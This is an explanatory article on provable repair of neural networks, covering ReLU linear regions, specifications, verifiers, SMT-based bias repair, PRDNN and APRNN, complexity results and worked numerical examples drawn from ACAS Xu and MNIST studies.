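# Repairing neural networks to be provably correct on chosen examples, and how far the guarantee reaches

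## What can be guaranteed about a neural network on chosen examples

Provable repair is a family of methods for changing a trained neural network so that it provably meets an exact requirement it failed to meet before. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which are tuned during training until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. The trained network usually does well on average but still fails on particular inputs. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives the example of SqueezeNet, an image classifier, in a version reduced to nine classes. It labelled 93.6% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but only 18.6% of 752 photographs picked from a collection that such networks commonly get wrong. Someone who knows which inputs fail may want a guarantee that those failures are fixed. The inputs on which the repaired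 network has to be correct are called the repair set.

The field borrows its tools from verification, which proves facts about programs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of aircraft-control networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. *Incorrect by Construction* (Papusha, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used a logic solver to make a digit classifier give chosen answers, including a deliberately wrong one, so the same method can be used to repair a network or to sabotage it.

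### Layers, ReLU units and linear regions

A network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, sums the products and adds a constant, its bias. In the hidden layers, those between input and output, the sum then passes through an activation function. The most important one here is the ReLU, max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes it as a switch that is off for negative inputs and on otherwise.

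Take a network with one input x, two ReLU units and one output y:

h₁ = max(x, 0)

h₂ = max(x − 1, 0)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The second unit has a bias of −1, and the output layer has weights 1 and −2. Which units are on depends on x:

- Below 0, both units are off and y = 0.
- Between 0 and 1, only the first is on and y = x.
- Above 1, both are on and y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x.

So the graph is flat, climbs to a peak of 1 at x = 1, and comes down again. The activation pattern records which units are on. Inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, so called because the whole network computes one linear function plus a constant there. With two inputs the regions are pieces of a plane, and with more inputs they are polytopes, bodies with flat faces. A network with n ReLU units has at most 2ⁿ patterns. Many never occur (here the second unit is never on while the first is off), but the number of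 possible patterns is why exact reasoning takes so much computation as networks grow.

It also explains why editing a network is awkward. Doubling the weight into the second unit, so that h₂ = max(2x − 1, 0), changes the slope on the right from −1 to −3 and moves the border of the region from 1 to 0.5. The output at x = 0.75, an input the editor may not have considered, drops from 0.75 to −0.25. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this combined change in slope and border "coupling", and they blame it for most of the difficulty of repair.

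### Writing the requirement down

A specification consists of a description of some inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet on all of them. For a single listed input x, Sotoudeh and Thakur write the condition as A·N(x) ≤ b, where N(x) is the vector of outputs and each row of the matrix A, with the corresponding entry of b, is one linear inequality.

That form is more flexible than it looks. A digit classifier has ten output scores, and the digit with the highest score is its answer. "This image is a 7" therefore becomes nine inequalities, as Papusha and colleagues spell out:

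y₇ > yⱼ for every other digit j.

Many classifiers end with a softmax, a nonlinear function that turns scores into probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the inequalities can constrain the raw scores instead.

In practice one requires slightly more, namely y₇ ≥ yⱼ + m, where m is a small positive margin. One reason is that linear programming works with ≤, which permits equality, and a solver that minimizes the change tends to stop exactly at the limit. In a small worked example by Sotoudeh and Thakur, the specification requires an output of at most −0.8 at one point and at least −0.2 at another, and the repaired network gives −0.8 and −0.2. For a classifier, stopping at the limit would mean a tie between two scores, and the answer would depend on a tie-breaking convention. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) breaks ties in favour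 of the smallest index, which would turn a tie between 3 and 7 into a 3.

Rounding can also undermine a guarantee, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that an input very close to a decision boundary can fall on either side of it depending on the software that runs the network. A margin larger than the rounding error prevents this at the chosen examples.

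### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of the evidence on repair comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a table of scores for possible manoeuvres that was too large for existing avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes how networks trained to approximate the table could replace it. According to Katz and colleagues, the early prototype reduced the memory needed from more than 2 gigabytes to under 3 megabytes.

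The prototype consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The prototype issues the advisory with the lowest score, so the inequalities are the reverse of those for the digit classifier.

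Researchers like these networks because they come with written specifications. Katz and colleagues list ten properties, φ₁ to φ₁₀. Under φ₃, for instance, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when a fast intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and closing. Under φ₈, when vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network may advise only "weak left" or "clear of conflict". φ₈ applies to the network N₂,₉, which violates it and has therefore become a standard test case for repair. A choice between two permitted answers does not fit into a single system of linear inequalities, so Sotoudeh and Thakur fixed one of the two in advance at each point, which is stricter than φ₈ but sufficient for it.

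### Verifiers and certificates

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and looks for a counterexample, an input that meets the specification's input conditions but gives a forbidden output. In the VNN-COMP competition, a specification file describes what a counterexample would look like. The verifier may prove that no counterexample exists, and that proof is a certificate. It may also find a counterexample, run out of time, or fail to decide.

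The small network above shows how the last case arises. Suppose the claim is that y ≤ 1.2 for every x between 0.5 and 1.5. Bound propagation, a method that takes little compute, carries limits forward layer by layer. It finds that h₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.5 and 1.5. These limits don't settle the claim, because the upper one is above 1.2. The true maximum is 1, but the method treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently. A more thorough verifier splits the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on. The network is linear on each half, so checking the endpoints is enough to prove the claim. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines a much sharper form of bound propagation with this kind of splitting.

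Splitting can take a very long time. Katz and colleagues proved that the general question is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it and look at the output, but a claim that none exists depends on the verifier's reasoning. So when two tools in the competition disagree, Ladner and colleagues require the one reporting a violation to produce a valid counterexample. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one.

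Verification holds the parameters fixed and checks whether the specification holds for all inputs, while repair determines whether any parameters exist that satisfy the specification on every input in the repair set. Wurm shows that this difference matters because verification multiplies unknown inputs only by constant weights, whereas repair multiplies unknown weights by other unknowns, so the constraints are no longer linear. A finite repair set at least replaces "for all inputs" with a list of separate conditions.

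### Why fine-tuning proves nothing by itself

The usual way to correct known mistakes is fine-tuning, which means continuing ordinary training on the inputs the network gets wrong, paired with the correct answers. Each gradient descent step shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the average error on those inputs. This often works. In four experiments with 100 to 752 of the difficult photographs, Sotoudeh and Thakur ran fine-tuning until the network classified every listed image correctly, and it succeeded each time.

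The fine-tuned network also classifies those images correctly, and running it on each one is enough to confirm this. A proof would not make these answers more correct, so the case against fine-tuning has to rest on something else.

Fine-tuning can end without correcting every chosen example. The network N₂,₉ got 3 of the sampled repair points wrong before fine-tuning and 181 wrong after 1,000 passes. A failed run of gradient descent doesn't show whether a different learning rate would have succeeded or whether no setting of the parameters could. A solver can distinguish these cases. The method of Papusha and colleagues returns either new biases or a proof that no change of the permitted kind would work. With all 752 photographs, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method proved that, for two of the ten layers they tried, their kind of repair could not work by changing that layer alone.

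Fine-tuning on the faulty inputs does nothing to preserve the network's other answers, and it can undo things the network had learned. Provable repair can do this too, because its proof covers only the specified inputs, though keeping the change to the network small may help protect the others. Provable repair has a clearer advantage on regions containing infinitely many inputs, since fine-tuning needs individual examples and can't train on all of them.

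### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The repaired network is correct" can mean at least four things. Below, N is correct at x if its output there meets the specification.

| Claim | What it covers | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on listed points | n named inputs | N is correct at x₁, x₂, …, xₙ |
| Correct on regions around them | every input in n named regions | for every i and every x in Pᵢ, N is correct at x |
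| Correct on the operating envelope | every input the system is meant to handle | for every x in E, N is correct at x |
| Correct with high probability | random inputs from a stated distribution D | Pr(N is correct at x) ≥ 1 − ε, with x drawn from D |

A network that is correct at the chosen points can still be wrong between them. For example, if the two-unit network is required to satisfy y ≤ 0.6 and the chosen inputs are 0.5 and 1.5, it passes at both, with y = 0.5. But at input 1, halfway between them, y is 1, which violates the requirement.

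The size of the region a guarantee can cover varies from input to input. The region is often a box around a listed input, within which each coordinate may change by at most δ. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary inputs to one ACAS Xu network. Around one, they found a changed advisory at δ = 0.05 and proved that there was none at δ = 0.025. Around another, they proved that there was none at δ = 0.1, the largest value they tried.

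A guarantee over the whole operating envelope demands much more. The envelope is easy to state for ACAS Xu. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives it as distances up to 60,760 feet, all angles, and speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. Property φ₇, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large, covers that entire space for one network, and it was the only one of the ten properties on which Reluplex reached no answer. For photographs, there is no complete specification to prove because, as Albarghouthi points out, nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat correctly.

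Even a proof over the envelope would cover only single decisions, but an aircraft receives a new advisory every second and moves in between. Bak and Tran modelled that loop and found collisions, even with perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight.

The probabilistic claim differs in allowing failures, as long as they are rare under D. Earlier certification work ran 1.5 million simulated encounters. This is good evidence about encounters like those simulated, but, as Katz and colleagues object, it doesn't prove that no faulty ones exist. An estimate from tests is also uncertain because the sample may have contained unusually few failures. A point guarantee puts no limit on the failure rate if D spreads smoothly over a continuous space, because any finite list of points then has probability zero.

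### Efficacy, generalisation and drawdown

Since the proof stops at the repair set, researchers measure what happens beyond it. Write acc(N, S) for the share of a set S on which N is correct, N for the original network and N′ for the repaired one. Let R be the repair set, G a set of similar inputs outside it, and U a set of unrelated inputs that represent what the network could already do. Then:

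efficacy = acc(N′, R)

generalisation = acc(N′, G) − acc(N, G)

drawdown = acc(N, U) − acc(N′, U)

The last two follow the definitions in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023). Higher generalisation and lower drawdown are better, and a negative drawdown means that the repair happened to improve unrelated answers. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested their repaired N₂,₉ on 5,466 counterexamples to φ₈ from outside the repair set. The original network got all of these wrong, and the repaired one got 5,176 right, a generalisation of 94.7 percentage points. The repaired network made no mistakes on 5,466 other inputs that the original had handled correctly, so drawdown was zero.

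A successful provable repair has an efficacy of 100% by construction. The other two figures are measured on samples that the experimenter chooses, and the choice isn't always obvious. Sotoudeh and Thakur reported no generalisation figure for the difficult photographs because the images had no common feature by which to pick out similar ones.

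## Finding new parameters with a logic solver

Repair treats a network's parameters as unknowns and solves for values that give the required outputs on the listed inputs. Papusha and colleagues did this with Z3, an SMT solver. An SMT solver checks whether a logical combination of arithmetic constraints can be satisfied and, if so, returns values that satisfy it.

### Examples to keep and examples to change

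The method starts with a network trained in the usual way and two finite lists of examples. The change set contains inputs that need a new answer, and the keep set contains inputs whose current answer must stay the same. The two sets share no examples, and together they make up the repair set.

Write θ for the trained parameters, Δ for the changes to them, and N(x; θ) for the network's output. The problem is to minimise ‖Δ‖, the size of the largest single change, subject to:

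N(x; θ + Δ) = y for every pair (x, y) in the keep set

N(x; θ + Δ) = y for every pair (x, y) in the change set

Δ = 0 for every weight

For a classifier, "= y" is shorthand for the inequalities requiring class y to score higher than every other class. The last line means that only the biases can change.

### Why the weights stay fixed

The solver receives one copy of the network for each example, because each input produces different values inside it. All the copies share the same unknown bias changes. Within a copy, a ReLU unit that receives the sum z and outputs h becomes two conditions: if z > 0 then h = z, and if z ≤ 0 then h = 0.

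The two-unit network from the previous section shows how this works. Its output was 1 at x = 1, which broke the requirement y ≤ 0.6. Put x = 1 in the change set with that requirement. Put x = 0.5, where y is 0.5, in the keep set, and require y to stay at 0.4 or above. (A range is easier to follow here than an exact value.) With bias changes d₁, d₂ and d₃, the network becomes:

h₁ = max(x + d₁, 0)

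h₂ = max(x − 1 + d₂, 0)

y = h₁ − 2h₂ + d₃

As long as the changes stay below 0.5, the first unit is on at both inputs and the second is off at x = 0.5. Only the second unit's state at x = 1 is still undetermined, and its sum there equals d₂.

- If it is off, y = 1 + d₁ + d₃ at x = 1, so d₁ + d₃ must be −0.4 or less. But the kept example needs d₁ + d₃ to be −0.1 or more, so this case has no solution.
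- If it is on, y = 1 + d₁ − 2d₂ + d₃ at x = 1. Here d₁ = d₃ = −0.05 and d₂ = 0.15 satisfy both requirements.

In each case, only constants multiply the unknowns, so the constraints are linear. This holds even when biases in every layer change at once, because a change in an early bias reaches the output only through fixed weights. If the output weight on h₁ were also an unknown v, y would contain v(1 + d₁), a product of two unknowns. Papusha and colleagues fixed the weights to avoid such products, though they expected solvers for nonlinear arithmetic to handle unknown weights in small networks.

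The peak of the graph has moved to x = 0.85, where y = 0.75, so the repaired network still breaks y ≤ 0.6 between the two listed points.

### Searching for the smallest change

An SMT solver answers yes-or-no questions, so finding a minimum takes a series of queries. Each query tests whether a solution exists in which no bias changes by more than α. "Satisfiable" means that the minimum is at most α, and "unsatisfiable" means that it is larger. Bisection sets the next α to the midpoint between the largest value known to fail and the smallest known to work.

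In the example, α = 0 fails and α = 0.25 works. The next four queries go as follows:

| α | Answer | The minimum lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | unsatisfiable | 0.125 and 0.25 |
| 0.1875 | satisfiable | 0.125 and 0.1875 |
| 0.15625 | satisfiable | 0.125 and 0.15625 |
| 0.140625 | unsatisfiable | 0.140625 and 0.15625 |

The exact minimum is 0.15. Every query halves the interval, so ten of them would narrow it to less than 0.00025.

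An "unsatisfiable" answer proves only that no solution exists within the constraints given to the solver. At α = 0.125, it rules out every combination of bias changes up to that size for the two examples together, but not larger changes or changes to the weights. The keep set can also prevent a repair, since changes of 0.1 would be enough without the kept example. If the solver runs out of time, it has not shown whether a solution exists.

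### Forcing one "1" to read "7"

Papusha and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They compressed each image from 784 pixel values to 100 numbers and used a network with 33 hidden units and 10 outputs. The keep set was ten images that the network classified correctly, one of each digit. The change set was a single image of a "1", which the modified network had to misclassify as a "7".

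They capped every bias change at 0.25 and used Z3 to find any solution within the cap, so smaller changes might also work. The repaired network gave the prescribed output on all eleven examples. The table shows the accuracy on each digit.

| Digit | Original (%) | Modified (%) | Change (points) | Modified after rounding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.6 | 73.9 | −23.7 | 68.9 |
| 2 | 92.4 | 89.6 | −2.8 | 91.1 |
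| 3 | 91.1 | 89.3 | −1.8 | 78.4 |
| 4 | 94.0 | 84.2 | −9.8 | 86.1 |
| 5 | 86.8 | 77.6 | −9.2 | 91.4 |
| 6 | 95.1 | 90.5 | −4.6 | 93.3 |
| 7 | 91.6 | 95.0 | +3.4 | 93.4 |
| 8 | 91.1 | 85.9 | −5.2 | 74.8 |
| 9 | 91.8 | 92.5 | +0.7 | 89.2 |
| 0 | 97.9 | 96.7 | −1.2 | 98.6 |
| Overall | 93.0 | 87.4 | −5.6 | 89.2 |

The "modified" column averages two choices of keep and change sets, and the last column averages three.

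Forcing the network to classify one "1" as a "7" lowered its accuracy on "1"s by 23.7 percentage points. This is probably because a bias adds the same amount for every input, so a change large enough to make one "1" read as "7" does the same to similar images. The rise in accuracy on "7"s fits this explanation. The keep set contained only one "1", so it put little constraint on how the network classified the others. Correcting a real mistake might do less damage, since it would not contradict what the network had learned about "1"s, but the experiment didn't test that.

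A larger keep set would protect more answers but make the problem harder to solve. Eleven copies of a network with 43 ReLU units already contain 473 on-or-off choices. Z3 took four hours to find a solution with exact fractions. After Papusha and colleagues rounded the parameters to 10 bits and switched to floating-point arithmetic, each call took 30 minutes. Ten bisection steps would therefore take 5 hours instead of 40. Rounding produces a slightly different network, and the guarantee applies to the rounded one.

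### Changing the weights of one layer

*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) repairs a network by changing the weights of only one layer. The earlier layers still compute the same values, so for each listed input the unknown weights multiply known numbers. The later layers have constant weights, so two unknowns are never multiplied together.

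This allows an ordinary verifier to find the repair. Goldberger and colleagues build a new network whose inputs are the weight changes, and use the verifier to check whether any input between −δ and δ gives the required answer. Such an input, which the verifier would normally report as a counterexample, is the repair. A binary search on δ finds the smallest change to within a small tolerance.

Their worked example has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs, h₁ − h₂ and h₂ − h₁. For the input (3, 4) the hidden units receive the sums −5 and 2, so h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2, and the second label wins. Suppose the first label is the correct one and the hidden layer may change. With w₁ to w₄ as the changes to its four weights, the hidden values are:

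h₁ = max(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5, 0)

h₂ = max(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2, 0)

The condition in the example is h₁ ≥ h₂. If no weight changes by more than δ, each sum can move by at most 7δ. At δ = 2/7 the second sum reaches 0, so both outputs are 0, the labels tie and the condition holds. But if the first label has to win outright, h₁ must be positive, which takes a δ above 5/7. Requiring even a tiny margin therefore makes the smallest repair two and a half times as large, because a different unit has to switch on.

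For several examples, the method makes one copy of the constructed network per example, as Papusha and colleagues do. No ReLU follows the output layer's weights, so repairing that layer is a linear program, which is much easier to solve, if the size of the repair is measured by its largest single change.

Goldberger and colleagues used this easier case to study watermarks, secret inputs with unusual labels that let a vendor recognise its own network. They trained an MNIST network with 150 hidden units and 100 watermarks to 97% accuracy, then looked for the smallest change to the output layer that would remove chosen watermarks. They used no keep set. Accuracy fell to 87% on average when they removed one watermark, to 59% when they removed five at once, and to 5%, which is below chance, when they removed all 100.

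How they measured the size of the change also affected the result. When they minimised the sum of all the changes, accuracy after removing one watermark averaged 94%, but was 56% in the worst case. For one watermark that they examined closely, minimising the sum changed only a single weight, while minimising the other measure changed almost all of the 1,500 weights.

A minimal change to the parameters does not guarantee a minimal change in behaviour. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) gives a small example in which raising one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects the output for one input but breaks a previously correct output for another. To address this, its method also minimises the original training error. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) objects more generally that a repair restricted to a few weights or one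 layer can still have a global effect on outputs.

A keep set, a set of points where the repaired network must keep its original decisions, addresses the problem more directly, at least at those points. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that freeing one weight and one bias in an eight-neuron network repaired it but moved its decision boundaries a long way. The fix was to require the repaired network to match the original's decisions on its four training points.

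### Why one hidden layer is already hard

Sotoudeh and Thakur describe repairing even a single layer as NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Goldberger and colleagues' method translates repair into verification, which shows that a verifier can solve repair problems. It doesn't prove that repair is NP-hard, because the translation would also work if repair were the easier problem.

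Results about training show that repairing even one hidden layer is hard in general. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that fitting the sum of two ReLU units to a finite list of examples is NP-hard, even when some choice of weights fits them all perfectly. This is a repair problem in which the hidden weights are free, the output weights are fixed at 1, and the specification demands an exact output at each listed input. A fast method that always repaired one hidden layer would therefore also solve this fitting problem. Training other kinds of units can be hard too. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) cites an older proof that training three units with simple on-or-off outputs is NP-complete.

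The number of cases makes the problem hard to solve. Each of k units can be on or off for each of n examples, which gives up to 2ⁿᵏ combinations, each with its own linear problem. For the 150 hidden units of the watermark network and five examples, there are 750 on/off choices, or up to 2⁷⁵⁰ combinations. Solvers rule out most combinations without examining them one by one, but no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

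When several layers are free, the constraints again contain products of unknowns, and the problem appears to get even harder. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) considers networks with one hidden layer in which all the weights are free. Training is in NP for networks with one output, but with two outputs it is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

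Wurm proved a similar result for networks with no ReLUs, where each parameter may vary within a narrow interval. Wurm was studying whether memory faults could drive a network into an unsafe state, but the proof uses one fixed input, so it also applies to finding parameters that repair one example. The proof requires some parameters to appear in two places, as they do in convolutional networks, and the case where each appears only once is open. The result implies that no translation into linear constraints with whole-number variables can stay reasonably small for every such problem, unless ∃ℝ and NP are the same class.

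### Larger networks and more than one layer

In *NNrepair*, Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) repaired larger networks, up to a 15-layer image classifier with 890,000 parameters, by giving the solver only a small part of the problem. They handled one class at a time and first looked for suspicious weights, which carried a stronger signal on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones. To repair the last layer, they let Z3 change only the five most suspicious weights and gave it five images to correct and five whose classification it had to preserve. In some tests, they added more images to preserve.

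To repair an inner layer without encoding the layers after it, they required each example to match an activation pattern common among correctly classified images of its class. A match makes the right answer likely but does not guarantee it. *Prophecy* (2025), a tool by Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, finds such patterns and can also pass them to a verifier. On one MNIST network, it proved in 15 seconds that a pattern for the digit 5 guarantees that answer. For the digit 2, after 20 minutes in all, it had ruled out six of the nine wrong answers and run out of time on the other three.

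In NNrepair, Z3 needed less than a minute per class to solve the constraints, but generating them took 15 to 60 minutes. Selecting more weights or examples often made the constraints unsatisfiable. The method produces a separate repaired network for each class and then combines them, for instance by voting or by merging the changes. The solver's guarantee applies to the separate networks, so the combined network has to be checked by running it on the listed examples.

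The benefits varied widely. On MNIST images with a planted white square that made the network output "7", repairing the last layer raised accuracy from 10.4% to 55.9% but lowered accuracy on normal images by 3.1 points. The same kind of repair gained only 3.8 points on the large classifier. For networks without a planted fault, repair improved ordinary accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, found a way to change several layers without multiplying unknowns together. Their tool, 3M-DNN, cuts the network in two at a chosen layer and sets the values this layer should produce for each listed input. The first part has to produce those values and the second part receives them as known inputs, so each part can be repaired as a one-layer problem. The tool tries many sets of values and keeps the smallest repair it has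 found when time runs out. This repair is correct on the listed inputs, but a smaller one may exist.

In a toy network, changing two layers instead of one reduced the total change from 2.21 to 2.11. The gain was even smaller on an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 20 units each. Across 2,000 repairs, each of a single input, the largest weight change averaged 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with one, and accuracy averaged 93.97% and 93.94%. The one-layer method usually finished within a minute, while the two-layer search had a limit of 1,000 seconds. Refaeli and Katz tried three layers once, on one input with a one-hour limit. The change was 0.25 and accuracy fell to 88.6%, which they attributed to the much larger search space.

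*WARP* (2026) extends the keep and change sets to Transformers, the type of network behind language models. It changes one layer just before the final classification layer to correct a set of "repair" samples while preserving the answers on a set of "remain" samples. It repeatedly approximates the effect of the change as linear and minimises a quadratic objective under linear constraints, instead of searching through cases exactly. Its guarantees come from the margins that the repaired network achieves on the samples.

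## Finding new weights with linear programming

Without the on-or-off choices that slow a logic solver down, repair would involve only linear constraints, and a linear program can handle thousands of them in polynomial time. We can't simply drop these choices, because a unit's weights determine both when it is on and what it outputs when it is on. Because of this coupling, the network's output for a fixed input changes linearly with a weight only until some unit switches on or off, which changes the slope.

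Two tools avoid this switching. PRDNN, by Sotoudeh and Thakur, uses the old weights to determine which units are on or off. APRNN, by Tao and colleagues, keeps an ordinary network and accepts only new weights that put every unit in the on or off state chosen for it beforehand.

### Two channels

PRDNN turns the network into a decoupled network, which has two copies of every layer. One copy, the activation channel, is the original network. It never changes, and it records which units are on for a given input. The other copy, the value channel, computes the output. A unit in the value channel outputs its sum, even a negative one, if its counterpart in the activation channel is on, and 0 otherwise. Both channels start with the same weights, so the decoupled network initially gives the same output as the original on every input. The repair then changes one layer of the value channel.

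To see why the output is linear in that layer's weights, take an input x and let Dᵢ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer i that is on in the activation channel and a 0 for each that is off. Treat a bias as a weight from an extra unit that always outputs 1. If the value channel has weight matrices V₁ to Vₙ, and no ReLU follows the last layer, then

N(x) = Vₙ Dₙ₋₁ Vₙ₋₁ … D₁ V₁ x

Now change Vⱼ to Vⱼ + Δ. Everything to the right of Vⱼ multiplies out to a vector r, the values entering layer j. Everything to its left multiplies out to a matrix L. Neither contains Δ, because the D matrices depend only on x and the activation channel. The new output is

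L(Vⱼ + Δ)r = N(x) + LΔr

Each unknown in Δ is multiplied only by constants. The formula is exact however large Δ is, whereas in an ordinary network it would fail once a unit switched. PRDNN changes only one layer because changing two would put unknowns in L or r as well. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, the value channel uses the tangent line at the activation channel's sum. This line is fixed for each input, so the same argument applies.

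The algorithm has five steps:

1. Copy the trained network into both channels and choose a layer j.
2. For each listed input x, compute N(x) and the Jacobian Jˣ, the matrix that gives the effect of each weight in layer j on each output.
3. Replace the output in the specification by N(x) + JˣΔ, which gives A(N(x) + JˣΔ) ≤ b.
4. Pass these inequalities for all the inputs to a linear programming solver and minimise the size of Δ.
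5. Add Δ to layer j of the value channel, or report that the program has no solution.

The program has one row per inequality and one column per weight in the layer. With nine classes, each of the 752 difficult photographs adds eight inequalities, so the program has 6,016 rows.

### The calculation on a small network

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the method with a network that, for positive x, has the same two hidden units as the earlier example but a different output:

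h₁ = max(x, 0)

h₂ = max(x − 1, 0)

y = h₂ − h₁

A third unit is on only for negative inputs. The output is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second.

Let w₁ and w₂ be the changes to the weights from x into the two units, and d the change to the second unit's bias. At x = 0.5 only the first unit is on, and at x = 1.5 both are. The constraints are therefore:

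−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5w₁ ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + d ≤ 0

The aim is to minimise |w₁| + |w₂| + |d|. The first line requires w₁ to be between 0.6 and 1. The second requires 1.5w₂ + d to be at least 0.8 + 1.5w₁, which is 1.7 when w₁ = 0.6 and more when w₁ is larger. Raising w₂ achieves this with the smallest change, because each unit of w₂ adds 1.5 to the left side and each unit of d adds only 1. So the smallest repair is w₁ = 0.6, w₂ = 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.133 and d = 0. The outputs become −0.8 and −0.2, and the changes add up to 1.733.

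The same weights would fail in an ordinary network. The second unit's sum would be 2.133x − 1, which is already positive at x = 0.5, so the output there would be −0.733. In the decoupled network, the old weights still switch this unit on at x = 1.

But the repaired network is now discontinuous. When the second unit switches on, its value jumps from 0 to 1.133, and the output jumps from −1.6 to −0.467. Ordinary ReLU networks are continuous, so none of any size can compute this function. Anyone deploying the repair therefore has to run a decoupled network, although Tao and colleagues point out that they only need to store the original network and the one new layer.

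### When the program has no solution

If PRDNN's linear program has no solution, then no change to that layer of the value channel, however large, can satisfy the specification while the activation channel and the other value layers stay fixed. A repair may still exist in another layer, in several layers at once, or in the same layer of the ordinary network, where changing the weights can also move the borders between linear regions.

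An example by Tao and colleagues makes this last point concrete. For positive inputs, their network is

h₁ = max(x − 2, 0)

h₂ = max(0.5x, 0)

y = −0.5h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

The network outputs 0.5 for all x ≥ 2. Suppose the output must be at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3 and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. The original network violates only the first requirement. All three points lie in one linear region, and a decoupled repair keeps the function linear there. The output at x = 3 would then be the average of the outputs at x = 2.5 and x = 3.5, which is at most 0.45, below the required 0.5. PRDNN therefore finds no solution in any layer.

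Yet changing two biases in the first layer of the ordinary network is enough. If the bias of h₁ goes from −2 to −3 and that of h₂ from 0 to −0.5, the outputs are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5. This moves the border from 2 to 3, so the graph can bend at the middle point.

### Keeping the architecture

APRNN looks for a repair that changes the network's parameters but keeps its structure. The unknowns are the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones. The weights of the later layers stay constant, so no two unknowns are multiplied together.

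To remove the on-or-off choices, APRNN assigns an activation pattern to each listed input. The pattern comes from running the original network on a reference point, which can be the input itself. For each hidden unit with sum z, the program then contains one of two conditions:

- If the pattern has the unit on, z ≥ 0, and the unit's output is z.
- If the pattern has the unit off, z < 0, and the unit's output is 0.

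These conditions are linear in the unknowns, so they can go into the same linear program as the specification.

The worked example has the same three unknowns, but the second unit must now stay off at x = 0.5. This is the important new condition, and it requires 0.5w₂ + d ≤ 0.5 (allowing a sum of exactly 0, which gives the same output). PRDNN's solution violates it, since half of 1.133 is 0.567. The smallest solution is now w₁ = 0.6, w₂ = 1.2 and d = −0.1. The changes add up to 1.9, compared with 1.733 for PRDNN, but the result is an ordinary network without a jump. The second unit's border has moved from 1 to 0.5, which APRNN allows because it fixes the states only at the listed inputs.

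The method is sound because every solution meets the conditions under which the linear formula equals the network's true output, so the specification holds at every listed input. But the conditions are stricter than necessary. A repair that switches a unit at a listed input may also be valid, and APRNN will not find it. If the linear program has no solution, that rules out only repairs with the chosen patterns and the chosen unknowns. Each run covers only one combination of patterns, which accounts for most of the method's speed.

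The three-point example shows that the choice of patterns can determine whether a repair is found. If each input supplies its own pattern, all three inputs stay in one region and APRNN fails as PRDNN does. Tao and colleagues get a solution by using 1.5 instead of 2.5 as the first reference point. Because the first unit is off at 1.5, it must now be off at 2.5 and on at the other two inputs. The repair with two changed biases meets this requirement. Guessing which pattern would help is much harder in a network with thousands of units.

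APRNN also needs activation functions with at least one linear piece. Hardswish, for example, is curved between −3 and 3 and linear outside that range, so APRNN requires every sum to be at least 3 or at most −3.

### Choosing a layer, a measure of size and the points

Refaeli and Katz showed that the smallest repair to one layer may not be the smallest overall, so it makes sense to try several layers. With up to 400 of the difficult photographs, Sotoudeh and Thakur found a repair in each of the ten layers they tried. With all 752, two layers had no solution and another run timed out. Trying all ten layers in sequence took 15 minutes for 100 images and a little over four hours for 752. Repairs to later layers generally disturbed other answers less.

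Repairing the last layer is a linear program even in the ordinary network, without a second channel or fixed patterns. The last layer is also often smaller. In an MNIST network, it has 1,000 weights, while the layer before it has 10,000. With the same 16,024 points, repairing the last layer took 18 seconds, and repairing the layer before it took about 11 minutes.

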